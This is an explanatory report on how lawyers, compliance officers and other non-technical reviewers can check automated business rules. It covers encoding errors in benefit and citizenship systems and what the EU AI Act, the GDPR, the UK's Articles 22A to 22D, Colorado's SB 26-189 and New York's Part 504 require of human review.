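# Human oversight of business rules by compliance officers, lawyers and other non-technical reviewers

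## What business rules are and where people can check them

A business rule is a statement of what an organisation decides or does under given conditions: who qualifies for a loan, when an insurer pays a claim, how much benefit a family receives. Banks, insurers, tax offices and welfare agencies apply many of these rules by computer. The people who know what the rules should be are mostly compliance officers, lawyers, tax experts and clinicians, and few of them program. A specialist of this kind who checks the rules is a domain reviewer. Take an invented rule for a household benefit, to which later examples will return:

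> A household qualifies if its monthly income is below 1,500 euros, or if its monthly income is below 2,000 euros and it includes a child under six or a person over 65, unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros.

Under the rule, a family with an income of 1,800 euros, a four-year-old and 3,000 euros in savings qualifies. The same family does not qualify if the child is seven and nobody in the home is over 65. The rule is definite enough that anyone who understands it can check whether the agency has followed it for a given family. Practitioners call such a rule "practicable" and use the word to distinguish rules from policies, as BRCommunity's *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules* explains. For example, nobody could check a single decision against the policy "We support families on low incomes".

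The main industry standard has a narrower definition still. It defines a business rule as one that the organisation itself can change or discard, which excludes outside laws. OMG's *SBVR — business jurisdiction* (2006) records the drafters' response to a query about the draft standard, which was that a business decides how to react to a law and then creates its own rules to comply with it. This matters to a reviewer because the rule that the computer applies depends on somebody's decision about how to comply with the law, and that decision can be wrong.

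The idea of running legal texts as programs dates back to at least 1986, when Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the 1981 British Nationality Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their paper, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, remarked that company pension and holiday rules have the same character as legislation. The commercial movement grew out of database work, starting with a practitioners' project in 1989. Vendors went on to sell banks and insurers rule engines, software that applies rules to the facts of a case and returns a result. The Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003) urged organisations to keep rules separate from procedures, run them directly in such an engine, and word them so that business people could check them. Governments later adopted the idea as "rules as code". An OECD working paper defines this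 as drafting legislation, regulation and policy in languages that computers can use, but Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* finds no settled agreement on what the label covers. Its meanings range from tools that help people draft ordinary laws to a legislature enacting the code itself.

### From source text to decision

An automated decision of this kind starts from a source text, such as a law, regulation, contract or internal policy. Someone interprets the text, and often a different person writes that interpretation as an encoded rule that a computer can apply. The rule engine then combines the encoded rule with facts about a person and returns a result. Sergot and colleagues published each of these stages, so their program is a good example.

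Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. The encoded rule concludes that a person acquires citizenship on a given date if three conditions hold: the person was born in the UK, the birth was on or after the Act's commencement, and a parent qualifies on that date. The engine worked backwards from the conclusion. To settle whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it looked for a rule with that conclusion, checked each condition in turn, and asked the user for any missing fact, such as Peter's date of birth or his father's status. The user could type "why" to see the rule behind a question, and "how" to see the chain of rules behind the answer. Where the Act uses a vague phrase such as "good character", the team left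 the judgement to people, so the program could give only a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

The first problems arise in interpretation. The team had to decide when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The Act points to the moment of birth, but nobody knows exactly when a foundling was born, so they chose the date of discovery. That choice is sensible, but it isn't in the Act, and a lawyer who saw only the finished program might never learn that anyone had made it. Later sections of the Act also kept forcing changes to earlier rules, so a reviewer who compared the first version with section 1 alone would have approved rules that needed changing. A provision on children born after a parent's death widened the meaning of a qualifying parent, and the provisions on legitimacy meant that every mention of "parent" needed a date.

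Tax law has the same structure. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through a section of the US tax code on profits from selling a home. The section sets out a general exemption and caps it at 250,000 dollars. Later paragraphs raise the cap to 500,000 dollars for certain couples and cancel the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. A programmer who stops reading early will write a rule that matches the paragraphs read so far but gets the law wrong.

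Errors at the encoding stage can be harder to see, because the encoded rule may read well. Under section 1(2) of the Act, officials must presume that an abandoned newborn has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A natural encoding makes the baby a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. In Prolog, however, "not" means "every attempt to show this has failed". If both parents are unknown, the engine cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby was not born to one and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament meant. Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and wrote the rule so that the engine could reach the unfavourable conclusion only after the user had identified both parents. A lawyer reading the faulty version as English would probably have approved it, but running it on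 the case of one foundling would have exposed the fault.

Most encoding errors are cruder than this. Citron's 2008 law review article, *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another gave food stamps to students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. Citron attributes such errors partly to programmers' lack of policy knowledge and their preference for yes-or-no questions. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention.

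Even a correct rule gives wrong results when it is applied to wrong facts. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no menu option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers could not correct this because the form was the only way to apply. In Colorado, caseworkers got around the faulty rules by entering fictitious data, which left invented facts in the case files. Officials published 5,943 pages of these workarounds.

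### Rule review and case review

A domain reviewer can check either the rule itself (rule review) or one decision that the rules have produced or proposed (case review). A rule affects every case the organisation applies it to, and even many case reviews usually don't amount to a rule review.

Suppose a programmer encodes "a child under six" in the household rule as "a child under five". The system now wrongly refuses families with an income between 1,500 and 2,000 euros who qualify only because they have a five-year-old. Every other family gets the right answer. If this affects one applicant in a hundred, a reviewer who pulls fifty files at random has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one such case, and must then notice that the refusal is wrong. A wrong refusal may also come from a mistyped income, which reveals nothing about the rule. Someone who reads the encoded rule beside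 the source text needs only to spot a five where there should be a six.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) documents a real case from Australia, where job seekers can lose their income support if they repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse for the latest failure to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. The employment department put the number of people affected at 964.

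An official had looked at the excuse in each of these cases, but nobody asked the question that the new law required. The agencies' quality checks didn't catch the omission either. The payments agency, Services Australia, had a system for checking whether legislation supported its decisions, but the Ombudsman thought the checks were unlikely to have found the error because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The employment department tested its software against its business rules before each release. Software can pass such tests for years and still not comply with the law, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested the department's software against the law.

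People came close to preventing the problem. In April 2021, while the bill was still in draft, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". The department replied that it intended no change to existing processes, and the matter went no further. The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

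In Colorado, too, caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's results, but the system still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron explains this largely by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias probably contributed, but the research she relies on concerns operators of automated systems in general, and the fictitious data suggest that caseworkers noticed plenty of errors. They lacked the power to correct a rule. In May 2005, a newspaper reported on a cancer survivor caught by the unlawful Medicaid limits, which were not corrected until March 2007. A single case can expose a bad rule, but only if somebody traces the result back to the rule and somebody else is obliged to fix it.

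The point predates most of this software. In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before they lose benefits. Soon afterwards, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings would not be enough to ensure accuracy and that agencies needed a quality assurance system, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. Hearings and other case reviews are still necessary, because a reviewer cannot tell from the rule alone whether a particular job seeker had a reasonable excuse or whether the income on file is right.

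### Written rules, learned models and mixtures

Reviewers can only check a rule they can read, and not every automated system contains one. Where people have written the rules, a domain reviewer can in principle find the condition that decided a case and compare it with the source text. How well this works in practice depends on the notation. Merigoux and colleagues report that France processed its income tax returns with 80,000 lines of code in the tax administration's own language, plus 6,000 lines in the general-purpose language C, and that only a handful of experts could audit it. Although every line was a written rule, a tax lawyer could read almost none of the code. The text of a rule also does not show how the engine treats a word like "not", or whether the facts fed into it are true.

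To build a learned model, developers supply a large set of past cases with their outcomes, and a training program adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the model's outputs closely match those outcomes. A model trained on past household applications might approve almost exactly the right families without containing the figure 1,500 anywhere. If officials used to refuse families with five-year-olds by mistake, the model would probably reproduce the mistake, and no line in it would correspond to the error. A domain reviewer cannot read the model and compare it with the statute, but can still read the list of inputs, a description of the training cases and the error rates for different groups, and can try the model on invented families. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a US state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility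 rules. If that is literally true, the agency's lawyers have no encoded rule to review and must rely mostly on testing the outputs.

A rule that a language model drafts, a person approves and an engine applies unchanged is still a written rule. If the language model instead decides each case itself, a reviewer has to treat it as a learned model, even when it explains its decisions fluently, because the explanation may not match how it reached the decision.

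Many systems are mixtures, in which a written rule uses a learned score. A bank may refuse any loan where the applicant's credit score is below 620. The household agency might use a model to estimate the chance that a family has undeclared savings, and send every family with an estimate above 0.7 to an investigator. A compliance officer can read the 0.7, ask who chose it, and object to what happens to a family during the investigation, but can't see how a given family came to score 0.71. Mixtures are easy to approve without enough scrutiny because the written part looks like a complete rule. Reviewers can guard against this by going through the conditions one by one and asking where each value comes from. Someone can check savings of 10,000 euros on a bank statement, but a score of 0.71 is an estimate, and approving the threshold doesn't show that the estimate is reliable.

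## What laws on automated decisions require of human oversight

The difference between written rules, learned models and mixtures also affects which laws apply. General provisions in four laws cover most cases: the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of the GDPR since its 2025 reform, and a Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. An organisation's duties depend on whether its system counts as AI, how much the decision matters to the person concerned, whether a human takes a real part in it, and who built the system. The tests for these differ from law to law. For example, the engine that applies the household rule is probably not AI under the EU's definition, but the GDPR clearly covers it if it refuses families on its own.

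The human oversight these laws require is mostly review of individual cases. None of the laws requires a lawyer or compliance officer to check an encoded rule against its source text.

### When a rule engine counts as AI

The AI Act applies only to an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Rule engines may not meet the inference requirement. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An engine that compares a family's income with a threshold of 1,500 euros seems to fit that exclusion exactly.

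However, the same recital counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that make inference possible. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, first published in February 2025, try to separate the systems the Act covers from those it doesn't. They exclude basic data processing, such as a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. They include expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs that developers built by encoding doctors' knowledge. The guidelines also mention deductive engines and "chaining", in which software uses the conclusion of one rule as a condition of another.

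By that description, the British Nationality Act program might well be AI, since its engine chained hand-written rules together to reach an answer. The household rule is a few comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "unless", so calling it AI would be a stretch. Engines that combine thousands of interlocking rules, like those in tax offices and insurers, are harder to classify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, the fact that people wrote every rule is a good argument that a system falls outside the AI Act, but the argument is weaker for an engine that reasons across many rules than for a simple table of conditions.

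A written rule that uses a learned score brings an AI system into the decision, because the model that produces the score infers. The position is less clear when a language model drafts a rule, a person approves it and an ordinary engine applies it. On a literal reading, people did not "solely" define that rule. But the finished engine infers nothing, and the person who approved the rule has arguably adopted it. The second reading seems more sensible, but an organisation that relies on it will want evidence that the person properly reviewed the rule before approving it.

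### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Even for an AI system, the Act's detailed oversight duties apply only if the system is "high-risk". Annex III lists the relevant uses, which include judging whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and setting prices or assessing risk in life and health insurance. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but a system that profiles people can't be exempt. A model that estimates whether a family has undeclared savings does profile people, so the household agency could not claim the exemption by calling the score a preparatory step. Article 6 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk.

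The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The deployer uses it. An agency that builds a model for its own use is both.

Article 14 is mainly a design duty on the provider. The system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use, through measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

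- Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. For the savings score, that would include knowing which kinds of family the model judges badly.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A reviewer should know whether 0.71 means that 71 in every 100 such families have undeclared savings, or only that this family ranks above one with 0.70.
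- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. A system could process ten thousand applications overnight and still comply if a competent person could monitor it, reverse its results and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

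Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

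Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that its provider has failed to register. A deployer whose Annex III system makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, must tell those people that it is being used. The remaining duties are to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment, obtain authorisation for certain police searches using biometrics, and cooperate with regulators. Under Article 27, public bodies, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and describe their oversight arrangements.

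Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits and credit, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at sixteen months, which gives the same date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, made the change. Reports have given conflicting start dates because Article 113 still sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but now exempts the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain these articles, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

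### Data protection law and the meaning of human involvement

Data protection law applies to personal data whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The household engine therefore falls under Article 22 if it refuses families without real human involvement, however simple its rule is.

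An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies more often rely on a law that authorises the automation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Under the authorities' guidelines, a token gesture by an employee does not count as human involvement, since organisations could otherwise easily avoid Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was similarly strict in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part had been much more than symbolic. Staff had made the decisions remotely,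 without hearing from the drivers, and Uber had not shown what qualified them to judge. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs evidence of what they did.

The Australian cancellations described earlier are hard to classify by this standard, because officials were meaningfully involved in judging job seekers' excuses but not in deciding whether to cancel the payments. A lawyer applying the GDPR to such a system would have to determine which of these was "the decision". The better answer is surely the cancellation, since that cost people their income.

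In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a case where one company calculated a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to do so. By the same reasoning, if the household agency stopped payments to every family that scored above 0.7, a caseworker's signature on the letter would probably not take the score outside Article 22. If the score only prompted an investigator to look at a bank statement while payments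 continued, the household agency would have a much better case that Article 22 did not apply.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

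An explanation of this kind can expose a bad rule. If the household rule were miscoded as "under five", a refused family with a five-year-old might learn that it would have qualified if the child had been four. Anyone who knows the source text could then spot the mistake. But this works only if the family asks for an explanation and someone in or near the family knows the correct rule.

The GDPR comes closest to requiring rule review in recital 71, which the court cited in *SCHUFA* when describing the safeguards that an authorising law must contain. These include technical and organisational measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. The authorities' guidelines also recommend regular quality checks and audits of algorithms. A sensible agency would read its encoded rules as part of that work, but the text does not require it to. An agency could plausibly claim to have met the standard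 by testing its software against its own specification, even if the specification misstated the law.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. When the AI amendments were published in July 2026, the law firm Garrigues reported that a separate package amending the GDPR was awaiting final approval. The Commission's original proposal for that package would make it easier to justify automated decisions in connection with a contract.

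### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. This makes it harder to count a quick look at a score as meaningful involvement.

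The main change is that solely automated decisions are now generally lawful. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health. Such decisions need either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The article also bars organisations from making solely automated significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for using data. The household rule uses income, ages and savings, so an equivalent British agency could automate it without first finding an exception. If the benefit depended on disability, the stricter conditions would apply.

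For every significant decision that is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without another Act of Parliament.

The UK data protection regulator's older guidance on AI, written for the former Article 22, gives some idea of what reviewers have to do. Under that guidance, reviewers should interpret and weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Routinely applying the recommendation does not count as review. British courts may consider *SCHUFA*, which postdates Brexit, but need not follow it.

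All four safeguards in Article 22C apply to individual decisions. If a hundred families with five-year-olds are refused and three complain, the agency has to reconsider only those three cases. The article does not require the caseworker who overturns those refusals to find the other ninety-seven families or to report the wrong number in the rule.

### Colorado's statute and rules

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual, whether or not the technology is AI. The employment law firm Littler notes that this includes tools employers had long before the recent growth of AI. The statute excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. It has no exclusion for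 rule engines, so unlike the AI Act, it can cover a rule written entirely by people.

The duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing, insurance and public benefits, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Insurers that fall under Colorado's separate insurance law count as compliant, and most health-care organisations are exempt except as employers. A company that builds a system only for its own use is a deployer but not a developer. The statute also excludes certain fraud prevention activities, which might include the household agency's savings score. It defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a state agency poorly, although the covered areas include public benefits.

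After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The statute defines that phrase in more detail than the GDPR or its UK counterpart. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. But the developer does not have to disclose source code for this purpose, so a reviewer could satisfy the definition without seeing the encoded rule.

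It is harder to tell whether an output influenced a decision that a person formally made. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested in August that relevant facts include whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence and whether the decision matched the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow its proposed presumption of influence to the standard in the statute.

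The attorney general adopted a revised version on 19 November and kept a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the key provisions. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the deployer needs evidence about how the person decided:

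- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- The decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The decision-maker had the authority to conduct that review and the subject-matter expertise for it.
- The deployer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

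*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's new regulations, which start on the same day, cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system isn't covered if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. California's rules would probably not apply to the careful hiring manager's employer in the first place, whereas Colorado's apply until the employer produces evidence for an exemption. Colorado's approach seems better suited to detecting token review, because it gives organisations a reason to record what their reviewers do.

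Override rates are hard to interpret when a system applies written rules. If the encoded rule is correct, an agency should rarely have grounds to depart from it, so a low rate may reflect a good rule, while a high rate may mean that caseworkers are correcting a bad one. If managers started collecting overrides for legal protection, the rate would become useless for distinguishing good rules from bad ones. A reviewer's independent check of payslips, ages and bank statements is better evidence of oversight, because it shows what the reviewer examined, whatever the decision.

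The presumption settles only whether the law covers the system, not whether anybody discriminated or decided wrongly. Staney reports that once the law applies, the deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. AI may not assist with the review. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also proposed that disclosures give specific reasons. Credit score and length of employment would have been specific enough, but a reference to "internal standards or policies" would have been too vague. Another August proposal would have reversed the presumption about when human review is commercially reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases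 Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

It is uncertain how soon these requirements will be enforced. In early December the rules were adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct a violation. The AI company xAI is challenging Colorado's legislation in federal court. The National Law Review dates the resulting stay of enforcement to 27 April 2026, before the new statute passed, and Staney reports that it lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties still begin on 1 January 2027, so an organisation that waits for the court could lack records of how its reviewers decided.

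### Where the laws leave rules unread

Suppose the family with the five-year-old asks for a human review. A conscientious caseworker confirms that the child is five and the income is 1,800 euros, and sees "child under five: no" on the screen. The caseworker has authority, training, time and the primary evidence, but the refusal will stand unless they also check the source text. Even without that check, the review may well satisfy every law described here.

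The refusal is still unlawful under the benefit legislation, and a court could overturn it, but the organisation has no duty to look for the error beforehand. The AI Act comes closest to imposing one, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their systems and meet accuracy standards. Those duties do not require a domain reviewer to compare the logic with a statute, and they probably do not apply at all to simple rules written by people, which are the rules a lawyer could most easily check.

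The table applies the four laws to significant decisions, such as those about the household benefit.

| Law | Written rule alone | Learned model | Written rule that uses a learned score | Duty to compare the rule with its source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably outside; less certain if the engine reasons across many rules | Inside if it serves a use listed in Annex III | Inside through the score, if the score serves a listed use | None; providers must test high-risk systems and manage their risks |
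| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if no person is meaningfully involved | Same test | Same test; the score can itself be the decision if the outcome draws strongly on it | None; safeguards should minimise errors |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards apply if no person is meaningfully involved | Same test, taking account of profiling | Same test; a reviewer who merely accepts the score does not count | None |
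| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Inside if the output materially influences the decision | Inside on the same test; the rules presume influence if the decision-maker saw the output | Same test and presumption; some fraud prevention uses fall outside | None; reviewers must be able to understand the principal factors |

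## Duties that finance and health regulation puts on compliance staff and clinicians

Some regulators of banks, trading firms and health insurers go further than the general laws and give particular staff a role in overseeing the logic itself. New York requires banks to test the rules that flag suspicious payments, and the board or a senior officer must certify every year that the whole system complies. EU law requires a trading firm's compliance staff to understand in general terms how its algorithms work. US banking guidance recommends that independent reviewers challenge models, but it does not cover most plain rule sets. Several US health laws allow only a clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

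### New York's annual certification

Banks use two main kinds of software to fight financial crime. Transaction monitoring searches completed payments for signs of money laundering, while sanctions filtering stops payments that US sanctions prohibit. Both rely heavily on written rules. A monitoring rule, or "detection scenario", might raise an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits of just under 10,000 dollars in one week, because US banks must report cash transactions above that amount.

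Part 504 of New York's banking regulations covers both kinds of software at state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) wrote it after investigations in which it found that poor governance by senior managers had led to weak monitoring. Institutions must test a monitoring system before and after it goes live, including the scenario logic, the incoming data and the resulting alerts. For the deposit rule, a tester would check that four deposits of 9,500 dollars raise an alert and that deposits from every branch reach the software. Institutions must also document their scenarios with the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them, keep analysing whether they are still relevant, and control and audit changes. Qualified staff or outside consultants must do this work, but they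 need not be compliance officers.

NYDFS weakened its first draft of the transaction monitoring rule in several ways. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes that the final rule requires the listed features only "to the extent they are applicable". NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, a marked-up comparison of the two versions, shows that the draft had required "easily understandable" documentation of the scenarios. The final text still requires documentation, but people outside the technical team no longer have to be able to follow it, which is a loss for domain reviewers.

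The draft also required the chief compliance officer, or an equivalent, to sign the annual certification, and warned of criminal penalties for an incorrect or false one. The final version requires the signatures of either the board members or one or more senior officers responsible for management, operations, compliance or risk, by 15 April. The signatories state that they have reviewed the necessary reports and opinions, taken "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance, and believe to the best of their knowledge that the programme complies. They can therefore rely on other people's work without ever reading a detection rule. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

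An institution that finds a serious weakness must document it and its plans for fixing it, and may be unable to certify compliance in the meantime. Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017) reproduces answers in which the New York State Department of Financial Services said it expected full compliance. A compliance officer with a long list of known faults must therefore judge whether any of them puts the institution in breach. *Penalties/Enforcement Actions* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations no longer warns of criminal penalties and refers only to the department's existing powers.

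In 2022, Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million over failures in its money-laundering controls and cybersecurity. According to Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Flexes Enforcement Muscle in Crypto Markets* (2022), the New York Department of Financial Services found that the company set its threshold for reporting unusual transactions too high and had too few staff to review them. Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto* lists both the inadequate monitoring system and the company's "improper" certification that it complied as breaches of Part 504.

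The department's 2025 case against Paxos, a cryptocurrency company, shows that compliance staff can understand some of the weaknesses in a system without getting them fixed in time. NYDFS's *Consent Order* against Paxos describes eleven businesses at the same small shopping centre in Florida that opened accounts without triggering an alert. Compliance staff acknowledged that the software was poor at linking related customers. As early as March 2020, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls said that if a suspicious pattern appeared, "we would not know until 2-4 weeks later". One network of customers laundered money through the exchange for about five years. Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures* reports that Paxos agreed to pay a penalty of 26.5 million dollars and to spend at least 22 million more on compliance.

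In a third case, Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used a vendor's estimates of how far a Bitcoin wallet was exposed to wallets with terrorist connections. Its system raised an alert only when exposure exceeded 1 per cent and blocked the payment automatically only above 10 per cent. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) against Block objected that sending any amount to such wallets is illegal and that the company had no risk analysis to support thresholds above zero. The vendor's estimates may be hard for a lawyer to assess, but any sanctions lawyer could have asked for the justification for the two thresholds and found that there was none. Block paid 40 million dollars for this and many other failings, which the department treated as breaches of its rules for money transmitters and virtual currency businesses rather than of Part 504.

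Block also had a backlog of unreviewed alerts that grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. A company with such a backlog has a clear incentive to raise its alert thresholds. The draft of Part 504 prohibited changes made because an institution lacked the resources to review its alerts, but the department removed that sentence. A compliance officer can still object that thresholds must be "designed to detect" suspicious activity, though the deleted sentence would have made that argument much easier.

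### What compliance staff must know about trading algorithms

The EU gives compliance staff a more direct role in algorithmic trading, where software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. The staff must also be in continuous contact with people who have detailed technical knowledge, so a lawyer need not read the code alone.

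Besides understanding, compliance staff need the power to act on a fault. Every firm must have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to reach someone who does. They also need enough authority to challenge the trading staff when an algorithm disrupts the market or raises suspicions of market abuse.

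A person chosen by senior management must authorise an algorithm's release and any substantial update, but that person does not have to work in compliance. The European Commission requires the firm to record when each material software change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it involved. The firm must also have procedures for telling compliance about any change to how its systems function. Once a year, the risk management function writes a validation report and informs compliance of any deficiencies. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must remedy the deficiencies.

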